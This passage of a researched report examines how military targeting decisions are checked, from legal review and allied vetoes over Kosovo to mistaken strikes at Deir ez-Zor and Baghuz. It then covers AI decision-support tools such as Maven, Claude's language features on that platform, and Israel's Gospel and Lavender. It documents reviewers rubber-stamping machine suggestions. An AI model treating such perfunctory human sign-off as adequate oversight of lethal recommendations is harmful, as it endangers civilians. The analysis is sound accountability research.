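A military lawyer can ask for more intelligence, point out that a strike would break the rules of engagement, or recommend a smaller weapon. Commanders can overrule the lawyer's advice, but they may be reluctant to, because they would have to explain that decision if the strike went wrong.

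The lawyer's question also differs from the analyst's, because the law sets no number for excessive harm. Three expected deaths might be excessive in a strike on an empty truck but not in one on a rocket store supplying daily attacks on a city. So a lawyer can properly object to a strike with a "low" casualty estimate or approve one with a "high" estimate. A fixed cutoff makes this easy to forget, so proportionality can be reduced to arithmetic even without AI.

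But lawyers also depend on the target file. In the briefing on Hawija, staff recorded no legal or political concerns and no civilian use of the site. The only collateral concern they listed was the warehouses on either side, so a lawyer who saw only that page would have had little to object to.

The Dutch had neither a lawyer nor an intelligence officer at the air operations center when they accepted the Hawija mission. They also could not verify the American intelligence, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). From July 2015 the Netherlands strengthened its team at the center, and by its second deployment, in 2018, a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer could advise the Dutch official who approved strikes. The Dutch cabinet pointed out that the commission had not concluded that better staffing would have changed the outcome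 in Hawija. An intelligence officer would probably have been more useful than a lawyer, because the most important unanswered question was how much explosive was in the buildings.

### When a commander calls it self-defense

Because soldiers under fire can't wait for a board to meet, the Joint Chiefs of Staff don't let the estimation method limit self-defense. Troops taking fire from a protected building can attack it without first getting it removed from the no-strike list. This exception gives commanders a reason to describe other attacks as self-defense, as the ground force commander did in Kunduz.

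The New York Times reported in 2021 that one American special operations unit in Syria had come to use the self-defense exception routinely. The unit ran a strike cell, a small team that directs airstrikes in support of ground forces. By late 2018 it was claiming self-defense for about 80 percent of its strikes, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them. Some claims may well have been genuine, since the unit was supporting Syrian fighters in heavy combat. But at that rate, most of its strikes bypassed the fuller review that an offensive strike would have received.

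On March 18, 2019, the strike cell called in an attack on a crowd beside the river at Baghuz, where the Islamic State was making its last stand in Syria. An American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb and then larger ones. The Times reported that staff watching a sharper drone video in Qatar had seen women and children and were shocked by a strike they had not known was coming. An Air Force lawyer there had the video preserved and reported a possible war crime, but it was too late to advise the commander.

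Military reviewers reached different conclusions about who had died. When the Times asked in 2021, Central Command acknowledged about 80 deaths. It counted 16 fighters and four civilians, and said it could not tell whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians. The Pentagon then ordered a new review led by General Michael Garrett, who concluded in 2022 that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded 15 more civilians. He found that the commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement, although some of the information behind the decision was wrong. The Pentagon published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how Garrett classified the dead.

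### Lower ranks and higher thresholds

Armed forces can also loosen approval requirements openly, by letting more junior officers decide or by raising the number of civilian deaths officers may accept. Israel did both after Hamas attacked it on October 7, 2023, according to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records.

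Within hours of the October 7 attack, an order let mid-ranking Israeli officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. In earlier wars, the Times found, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten. On a few occasions after October 7, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. The military tightened some of the rules that November, but they remained looser than before the war.

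The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It said it made the changes in an unprecedented conflict against an enemy that hid among civilians. A higher threshold doesn't by itself make a strike unlawful, since the officer must still judge whether the harm is excessive for that target. But 20 deaths are much harder to justify for an ordinary fighter than for a senior commander, and the new rules let a mid-ranking officer make that judgment without asking a superior.

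The Israeli estimates could also be unreliable. The Times reported that officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building from phone activity across the wider neighborhood. This method can badly undercount civilians when many families have moved into one house, and a high threshold for permitted civilian deaths does more harm when the estimates are too low.

### What approvers take on trust

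According to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instructions, operational experience shows that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Yet the instructions assign identification to someone other than the analyst. The analyst must confirm that someone has identified the target, and stop if nobody has, but isn't responsible for checking whether the identification is right. This division of labor is sensible because a short course in weapon effects doesn't prepare an analyst to investigate an enemy's supply network.

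A wrong identification can also make the casualty estimate wrong, because the analyst counts civilians inside a target only if there is some sign that they are there. If staff made an estimate for the Minab school while its file described a military building, they probably left out the children in the classrooms. A smaller missile or a night attack could have saved many of those children, but nobody reading the estimate would have known that children were there.

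## When have people stopped a mistaken strike?

There are few public examples of people stopping a mistaken strike, and the known cases come mostly from the end of the targeting cycle, when a crew holds its fire or a commander turns aircraft around. In some cases, the decision corrected a factual error. In others, the person who refused knew what the target was and thought attacking it would kill too many people or do too much political damage.

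### Crews who looked again

The crew of an attack helicopter saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used, and thought they might be laying a bomb. The crew did not have to attack immediately, so they moved to look from another position. From there they could clearly see that the two were children, and they held their fire. Lewis and Ilachinski describe this as "tactical patience", or taking time to verify a target when the situation allows.

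The other example is a soldier at a checkpoint. A car had ignored his warnings and kept coming after he fired a small warning flare. He noticed the air was hazy and decided he had time for a second flare before he had to shoot. The driver saw that one and stopped.

In both cases, someone caught the mistake during identification, the last check before an attack, and the person who had the doubt also controlled the weapon. The camera operator at Kunduz had a new angle and a good reason for doubt too, but he had to persuade other people. Lewis and Ilachinski give no dates or places for their two cases, so outsiders can't verify them.

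After launch, a crew may still have a few seconds to steer a guided missile into open ground. Israel has released videos that appear to show its crews doing this when civilians came into view. But armed forces choose which videos to publish, so outsiders can't tell from them how often diverting a missile works. Lewis and Ilachinski found that in recent American operations, people or vehicles moving unnoticed into the target area were a leading cause of civilian harm, and that operators who did notice them often had too little time to abort the attack or divert the weapon. Drone operators are more likely to miss people or vehicles entering the area when they zoom in on the target just before firing. Some forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire, when stopping the attack was still easy.

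Target vetting should catch many more mistakes than this, since intelligence agencies review doubtful targets while there is still time to drop them. But they do this work in secret, and no armed force appears to have published a list of the targets that vetting removed.

### What allied vetoes changed over Kosovo

The best-documented refusals come from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On April 3, President Jacques Chirac of France saw the Yugoslav interior ministry burning and asked President Clinton for a say in what NATO bombed. *Bombing by Committee* (Priest, 1999) describes the deal that followed. Chirac could review any target in Montenegro, a Yugoslav republic trying to stay out of the war. Prime Minister Tony Blair could veto targets for B-52 bombers flying from Britain. All three leaders would review targets that might cause high casualties or affect many civilians.

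France used this power the most, usually to delay or soften an attack. American commanders wanted to hit the electrical grid in the first week and cause damage that would take days or weeks to repair. The French refused, and the Americans then proposed using a weapon that drops spools of graphite thread onto power lines and short-circuits them. France eventually agreed, and in early May the weapon cut off 70 percent of Yugoslavia's power, most of it for less than a day. Three weeks later, France accepted heavier strikes that also disrupted the water supply.

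According to Priest, the French permanently refused only one target, a bridge in Belgrade where scores of Serbian volunteers were standing as human shields. But Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the bombing, told the Senate that France had vetoed targets repeatedly, Tully (1999) reported. Short also said that the vetoes had lengthened the war and put American pilots in more danger, according to CBS News. The two accounts may partly differ over what counts as a veto, since a commander might count a target that was approved only after weeks of delay.

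*Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cites a count of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved. Of these, 495 (about 64 percent) also needed higher approval, which often took another two weeks. More than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended, so forces never attacked them under that process, though nobody had formally rejected them. Officials also canceled some approved targets over possible civilian harm, and a few missions turned back after the aircraft had set out.

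These figures are the closest public substitute for a rejection rate. They show how many targets went up for review and how many got stuck, but not how many the reviewers refused or why. No armed force appears to publish the share of targets it rejects at validation, or the share of strikes that its commanders and crews call off. Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret. If a board rejects 2 percent of targets, the files may be excellent or the board may be careless, and outsiders could tell which only if they knew how many bad targets had reached it.

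One of the aborted missions shows how hard it can be to establish who stopped a strike. On April 12, aircraft were heading for two television towers in Belgrade, one on top of the Socialist Party's headquarters. The Pentagon had warned Western reporters to stay away, but then heard that some were inside. According to Priest, General Joseph Ralston, acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered the jets to turn around.

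*Close Call* (Sloyan, 1999) describes a very similar incident in late March, when NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, called off two stealth aircraft that were minutes from the state broadcaster's headquarters. Clark blamed "lawyers", senior officers' aides credited a veto by Chirac, and Air Force officials credited the president of CNN, who had learned of the plan and angrily phoned the Pentagon. A White House official said the real reason was the leak to CNN. If so, the cancellation was a security precaution rather than a case of someone catching a mistake.

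NATO attacked both buildings in late April, after warning journalists again. Its worst-case estimate for the party headquarters was 350 dead, including 250 civilians in nearby apartments. The two attacks reportedly killed about ten people. The risk to a few Western journalists had stopped the aircraft on April 12, but the much larger estimated toll among Belgrade residents only delayed the strike.

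Nearly all of these were judgments about proportionality or politics. France, for example, did not dispute that the bridge had been correctly identified. Senior political review did little to catch errors of fact, and in the same campaign Clinton approved the attack that hit the Chinese embassy. In later coalitions, "red card" holders could refuse their country's part in a strike, but public accounts of such refusals are rare. A refusal may not stop the strike if another country's aircraft can take over the mission.

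### The strike near Deir ez-Zor

On September 17, 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian forces used aircraft to attack a camp near the Syrian city of Deir ez-Zor that they thought belonged to ISIS. The fighters there were almost certainly allied with the Syrian government. Several people had seen signs of the mistake before the first bomb fell, and a phone call from Russia finally ended the attack.

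The strike on Syrian forces at Dayr Az Zawr began when analysts wrongly decided that a vehicle they were tracking from the air belonged to ISIS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* says the vehicle drove to a camp with tents, tunnels and fighting positions, where people treated its occupants "with deference". The analysts concluded that everyone in the camp was ISIS too. US Central Command's public summary of the findings, *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), says that the fighters wore no recognizable uniforms and that observers had seen no flags.

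The video also showed a tank. An analyst who had never seen ISIS use one typed into a chat room, "What we're looking at can't possibly be ISIL" (another acronym for ISIS). His argument was reasonable, but Air Force Times (2016) reported that other staff had recently seen ISIS capture a tank from the Syrian army in the same area. Nobody passed the analyst's doubt on to the people making the decision. A commander who heard both sides might have asked for more evidence.

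Other warnings failed in much the same way. Porter, in *US strikes on Syrian troops*, found in the redacted summary of the investigation that an Air Force intelligence station had raised concerns about the identification, possibly the same ones as in the chat room. The concerns never reached the commander of the air operations center in Qatar or his staff. A map available in the center contradicted the one the staff were using to see who held which ground, but the officials who chose the target said they hadn't known about it. About half an hour before the attack, someone reported a possible flag in the target area, but nobody acknowledged the call. The investigators attributed this to "task saturation and target fixation", according to the summary as quoted in Airwars' *Coalition admits four key allies killed at least 15 Syrian troops* (2016).

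The staff had started with deliberate targeting and then switched to a dynamic strike. The investigators found it unclear who had the authority to make the switch. There was also no obvious need for the switch, since tunnels and defensive positions don't move. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the investigation, said the mixture of the two processes had allowed planners "to not fully and critically second-guess their conclusions". The center also had no analysts assigned to argue against the identification, a role known as a red team.

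The coalition had one more chance to catch the mistake before it attacked. Because it had not operated much in this area, it phoned the Russian military, Syria's ally, to give advance notice of a strike for the first time. The caller said the target was nine kilometers south of the city's airfield instead of nine kilometers south of the city. The Russians raised no objection. Porter quotes Coe as saying that the Russians would have warned the coalition if they had heard the right location, but Air Force Times reports that Coe was less sure.

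The attack started just before two in the afternoon and lasted nearly an hour. The Russians soon phoned back, but they would give their message only to their usual contact, who was on the other side of the base, and not to the colonel who had answered. The warning took 27 minutes to get through, and in that time aircraft carried out 15 of the day's 37 strikes. The center stopped the attack as soon as it understood the message, and Coe said the attack would otherwise have continued.

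Investigators working from overhead video could confirm only 15 deaths, but thought the true number was much higher. Russia counted 62 dead and 100 wounded, and said the attack had opened the way for an ISIS offensive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon says human errors led to mistaken bombing of Syrian-backed forces* (2016). The attack also helped destroy a ceasefire that the United States and Russia had just negotiated.

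Porter suspects that the strike was deliberate. He notes that the Pentagon had opposed the military cooperation with Russia that the ceasefire called for, and that the summary doesn't explain how the caller got the location wrong or why the staff abandoned the slower process. The investigation was not independent, because Lieutenant General Jeff Harrigian ordered it and received its results, and his own operations center had directed the attack. But *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*, by Pellerin, reports that Coe's team interviewed more than 70 people and found no intent to hit Syrian forces. The phone calls are also more consistent with a mistake. A commander who wanted to bomb Syrian troops would have been safer not phoning Russia, and would have had little reason to stop at once when the Russians called.

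The Russians had no formal role in the targeting cycle. They succeeded where the analysts had failed because they knew whose camp it was and could reach people who could end the attack. The two militaries had set up the hotline to keep their aircraft apart, and it seems to have been lucky that it also helped check target identification.

### A warning that got through

A warning can also reach the right people without changing their decision. In May 2017, American forces were watching a wanted man at a compound near al-Qaim, on the Iraq-Syria border. They had seen two children in the courtyard. Seven men then gathered under an overhang beside the building where the children were thought to be.

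Before the attack, a screener phoned into a line shared by the aircrew and the unit that had requested the strike, and told them the children were still in the building. The unit accepted the risk and the strike went ahead. Analysts then worried that the roof had collapsed and injured the children. The coalition's *CIVCAS Allegation Closure Report, Allegation No. 484* (CJTF-OIR, 2017) records that a review found no visible damage to the building and no sign that anyone but the five men under the overhang had been hurt. Overhead video often misses casualties indoors, however, so the review could have missed injuries to the children.

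The screener told the decision-makers about the children directly. The screeners in the Uruzgan case could not do this, and a pilot relayed their report as "possible" children. In this case, the unit knew the main fact when it judged proportionality. People may disagree with that judgment, but a better channel for warnings would not have changed it.

### The directives in Afghanistan

A commander can also prevent mistaken strikes by changing the rules for a whole class of strikes. In July 2009, NATO headquarters in Afghanistan issued a tactical directive telling leaders to "scrutinize and limit the use of force like close air support" against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. Close air support means air attacks that help troops fighting on the ground.

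Civilian deaths then fell, especially from air attacks. These are the United Nations mission's counts of civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces:

| Year | All deaths | Deaths from air attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 |

Over the same two years, the number of civilians killed by insurgents rose sharply, so a quieter war doesn't explain the fall. Lewis and Ilachinski report a smaller reduction of 20 percent for the first year.

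The directive probably helped, but nobody can say how much. Headquarters also changed its guidance for checkpoints in the same period. The United States sent tens of thousands more troops in 2010, which gave some units alternatives to calling in aircraft but also led to more fighting. One air attack can kill a hundred people, so yearly totals vary for reasons unrelated to policy. The directive came halfway through 2009, so that year is a poor measure of either the old rules or the new ones.

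The changes that followed are better evidence. CNA's analysts studied the strikes that still went wrong in 2009 and 2010, and found that forces had become more careful about bombing compounds but continued to attack groups of people in the open. Headquarters clarified that the directive also covered those strikes, and the harm from air attacks fell. The analysts also looked at second strikes that had hit people rushing to help the wounded. Crews had attacked again because the first strike had failed, without properly reassessing who was there. New guidance, sometimes with extra surveillance, reduced that risk too. Lewis and Ilachinski don't publish counts for each change, but it is probably not a coincidence that harm kept falling in the kinds of strike that headquarters had just addressed.

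Units also found other ways to fight. One placed snipers in advance so it would not need air attacks on buildings when it came under fire.

More restrictive rules sometimes did harm. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians. Soldiers then had one fewer way to warn a driver before shooting at the car, and analysts found that civilian harm rose overall.

### What the successful checks shared

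The table covers the cases in which somebody's objection changed a particular strike.

| Case | Where the objection took effect | Grounds | Who could act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children digging in a road | Identification during the attack | Error of fact | The crew | The crew held its fire |
| Car at a checkpoint | Identification during the attack | Error of fact | The soldier | The soldier held his fire |
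| Belgrade television towers | Change on the day | New information about who was inside | Acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs | A delay of nine days for the party headquarters |
| Yugoslav power grid | National approval | Proportionality and politics | President of France | A later attack with a milder weapon |
| Belgrade bridge | National approval | Proportionality and politics | President of France | No attack |
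| Camp near Deir ez-Zor | A phone call from outside the cycle | Error of fact | The air operations center | The attack ended after 37 strikes |

In every case that depended on the facts, somebody contributed new information instead of reviewing the same evidence. The helicopter crew looked from a different angle, and the Russians knew the camp firsthand. The information also went directly to the person who controlled the weapon or to someone who could stop the attack. The analyst near Deir ez-Zor was right, but he could only type his assessment into a chat room and hope that somebody acted on it.

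Time alone mattered less. The helicopter crew needed perhaps a minute, while observers had watched the Syrian camp for many hours and grown more confident in their mistaken judgment. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and researchers and officials chose which ones to describe. But the failures at Uruzgan and Kunduz fit the same pattern.

Another advantage of the French veto was that an attack could not go ahead until France agreed. Near Deir ez-Zor, the attack would go ahead unless somebody intervened, so an unanswered call about a flag had the same effect as an approval. Requiring consent makes a failure to respond less dangerous for people near the target, but it also delays attacks on real military targets. According to GAO, some senior officials estimated that political limits had made the Kosovo campaign two or three times as long. They mainly blamed NATO's decision to escalate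 gradually, and nobody has measured the effect of the slow approvals separately. But if the approvals did prolong the war, some civilians killed in the later weeks of bombing might otherwise have lived.

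## Which targeting tasks does AI now do?

Decision-support systems now do much of the searching, ranking and matching in the targeting cycle. This software sorts intelligence and suggests targets, priorities or weapons to the people who decide. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, compared with the 778 fixed targets that NATO's commander approved during the whole Kosovo campaign. People still set the objectives, and the American and Israeli militaries both say that people make the final decision to attack.

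| Phase | What software can do | What people still do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Suggest courses of action | Set objectives, limits and rules of engagement | Thin: one former official's description |
| 2. Target development | Combine intelligence, detect objects, suggest and rank targets | Confirm detections, vet and validate targets | Good for the United States, mostly anonymous for Israel |
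| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match targets with weapons, search for protected places nearby | Choose the weapon, estimate civilian harm | Official and company demonstrations, with little about wartime use |
| 4. Commander's decision | Present ranked options | Approve, reject or amend | Commanders' statements, but no records of how they review targets |
| 5. Execution | Pass on the order, display the attack | Give the order and carry it out | Official demonstrations |
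| 6. Assessment | Review damage reports, propose new targets | Judge the damage and decide whether to attack again | Press reports |

### From a sensor to a strike order

"Maven" can refer to Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, develops AI that recognizes objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, is the platform where staff see those detections next to other intelligence and plan strikes. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research organization. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

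In the invented example of the truck that left the rocket warehouse by the port, the platform first gathers any sensor data and reports that might show the truck. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult separate terminals for drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said staff had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

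Next, a computer vision model trained on many labeled pictures searches the images. It puts a yellow box around anything that resembles a truck or a launcher, and an operator confirms or rejects the label. Operators can do this very quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

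The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during preparations for the Iran war.

The platform then uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the truck. The Decoder, relaying a Guardian report, says the platform also factors in how many of each weapon remain and how well they have worked on such targets before, and assesses whether a strike would be lawful. The legal assessment would have software doing part of a lawyer's work, but the public evidence for it is much weaker than for the other functions.

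In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks one of these options, orders the strike and watches the result on the same platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this. But the demonstrations leave out most of the approval process. The Post's sources said every target still needs human vetting and sign-off, usually by a three-star commander, whether or not software suggested it.

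Manson watched the system's developers at work in 2023 and 2024. She told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people had been involved at six points in the decision process. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

Palantir also makes software to look for civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a "collateral concern check" that searches a set distance around a proposed target for places on the no-strike list or in other data the user chooses. Another tool, with optional AI, can search photographs, social media and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, and a targeting officer accepts or rejects what it finds. Before the Hawija strike, such a search might have found the refugees living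 nearby, if anyone had reported them. The article describes company demonstrations, and it isn't publicly known how much staff used the tools in Iran. David Deptula, a retired general who finds the tools useful, doubts they would apply in a war with China, where forces might face thousands of targets a day.

The best-known measure of how much staff Maven saves comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. The corps had already used Maven to help Ukraine, and on its busiest day, according to Kraus, it passed 267 suggested targets to Ukrainian forces. Kraus doesn't say how many of them Ukraine attacked.

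Some reports overstate the speed of AI targeting. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. The figure comes from a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's computer vision work. He was describing the rate that Army leaders hoped their units would reach with Maven's help.

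### What Claude did

Computer vision finds objects in pictures, while large language models such as Anthropic's Claude work mainly with text. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude then powered the Maven Smart System's language features. According to CSIS, staff can upload documents and ask questions about them, or set up assistants that draw on their own organization's information. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action.

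Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran war vary. Albergotti reported that it scanned and summarized documents, and thought such models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role, in which commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Klare describes what commanders could do and gives no figures for how often they did it.

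Defense One (2026) objected to reports that made Claude sound like the center of the operation, when it is one part of a larger platform. Phrases like "AI-selected target" are therefore hard to interpret, because the target might have come from a computer vision model, Claude's summary of an intelligence report, or an old list that the platform only displayed and ranked. No public record of the Iran campaign distinguishes between these sources.

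The Pentagon was already trying to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out its products within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven.

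### Targets suggested and targets struck

Officials published running totals of the targets US forces struck in Iran. The table uses figures from Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), the Post and Klare.

| Date in 2026 | Targets struck since February 28 | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | Central Command |
| March 5 | More than 2,000 | Central Command |
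| March 11 | 5,500 | Central Command |
| April 8 | More than 13,000 | White House |

None of these figures is a count of targets that AI suggested. The only public figure is "hundreds", which The Decoder attributes to the Post's reporting. If that figure is right, at least some of the first thousand targets came from elsewhere. Nobody outside the military knows how many of Maven's suggestions passed review. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites, such as the base at Minab, normally come from lists that the United States has built over decades. Two of the Post's sources said that Israeli intelligence also supplied many of the locations.

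News reports often merge the two numbers. Tech Brew wrote that Maven "helped pick and prioritize around 1,000 targets" on the first day. CSIS says more carefully that US forces used Maven to "help strike" them, which could mean that Maven ranked targets analysts had found years earlier.

Shyam Sankar, technology chief at Palantir, which sells the Maven Smart System, predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). CSIS estimates that forces can strike ten times as many targets in a day as they could before Maven, but that number also depends on aircraft, missiles and years of planning. Manson, who has reported that Maven supported the campaign, cautioned that the number of targets struck on the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

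The totals also don't show how long each review took. Many people worked at the same time, and staff had probably approved most of the fixed targets before the war began, so the average of 86 seconds per target (24 hours divided by 1,000 targets) doesn't measure review time. Albergotti reported that human reviewers normally look at preapproved fixed targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot", but he gave no figures for how long they take or how often they reject a target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

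### How accurate are the detections?

The most quoted accuracy figures are old. A 2024 Bloomberg report, summarized in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, said that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Airwars reports that accuracy could drop below 30 percent in desert terrain, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also caused problems in Ukraine.

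Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these numbers probably don't describe current models, but the military doesn't appear to have published newer ones. In his keynote at the 2025 GEOINT Symposium, Vice Admiral Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants (Whitworth, 2025). He measured the year's progress by speed, reporting that latency, the time between an object's appearance and its detection (Defense One, 2025), had fallen by 80 percent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had also accredited two AI models against its own standards. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions "high accuracy" without giving a rate.

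A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a model because it doesn't separate the objects the model misses from those it wrongly flags. Suppose a model examines 10,000 trucks, of which 20 carry rockets. It finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 100 trucks. It has classified 99 percent of the trucks correctly, but only 18 of the 118 it flagged (15 percent) carry rockets. When real targets are rare, the person who reviews the flagged objects has to reject most of them.

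Even a correct detection can lead to a disastrous strike. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader near Barisha, in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show the commander who was inside.

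Military records may not show where software contributed to a mistake. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that computer vision had helped find them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used in targeting the strike that killed him, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was one of the 85 the technology officer had described. Without records of which strikes used AI, investigators can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without it.

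### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other sites, while Lavender proposes people. Tech Brew reports that Israel's target-generating software produced about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before it was introduced. According to a Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military used up a list of Hamas targets that it had compiled over years, and AI tools supplied enough new ones to keep up the pace of bombing.

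Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars. An Israeli intelligence source who reviewed its suggestions described spending 20 seconds on each, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

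Responsible Statecraft gives Lavender's false positive rate as 10 percent. If that means one wrong name in ten, and if the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed as linked to Hamas. Someone spending 20 seconds on each name seems unlikely to have found many of them. But these details come largely from anonymous sources, and the 20-second check was one person's routine, which others may not have followed.

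The Israeli military says that it uses such systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of targeting. It says that in later stages the intelligence is corroborated and legal advisers review the attack, and that human analysts make the final decision on targets.

The source's account and the military's reply could both be true, because the source was describing one stage of the work and others may well have followed. Later reviewers could have caught Lavender's mistakes if they went back to the intercepts and other evidence linking a person to Hamas. But if they only estimated civilian harm and checked that a Hamas fighter would be a lawful target, they were relying on the 20-second review for the person's identity, much as senior officers relied on the location in the Belgrade file. Israel doesn't appear to have published how many of Lavender's names later reviewers removed, which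 would be the best evidence for its side.

### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia deadlier?

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to measure what happened to civilians after Maven was introduced in a war. Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Manson's book dates Maven's introduction there to December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

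| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. There were about 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven and 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher death rate per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weak evidence by itself. With so few strikes, a difference that large would occur by chance perhaps one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

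Maven could have led to more strikes by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each one.

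Maven may not have influenced many strikes at first. Its detections flickered on and off because the algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, and operators found this so distracting that they disconnected the software. They returned to it only after a Maven contractor worked alongside them to improve it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, which helped win over some skeptics. Even then, according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

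The study shows that two things happened at about the same time, but it can't show that one caused the other. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), suggests causation, but the article itself names the other changes and says that too few cases are known to draw significant conclusions about AI. Its more modest claim is better supported. It says there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, as its advocates say AI will. The figures don't rule out these benefits, since Maven could have prevented some mistakes while looser rules caused more. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

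## How well do people check a machine's recommendation?

People who review a machine's suggestions can show automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough independent checking, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when there is good reason to follow it. In targeting, automation bias could lead someone to approve a strike on civilians because software labeled them a threat, and algorithm aversion could lead someone to dismiss a correct warning that civilians are nearby.

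Experiments have found both, and the result seems to depend largely on what people can check for themselves and on whether the question is factual or moral.

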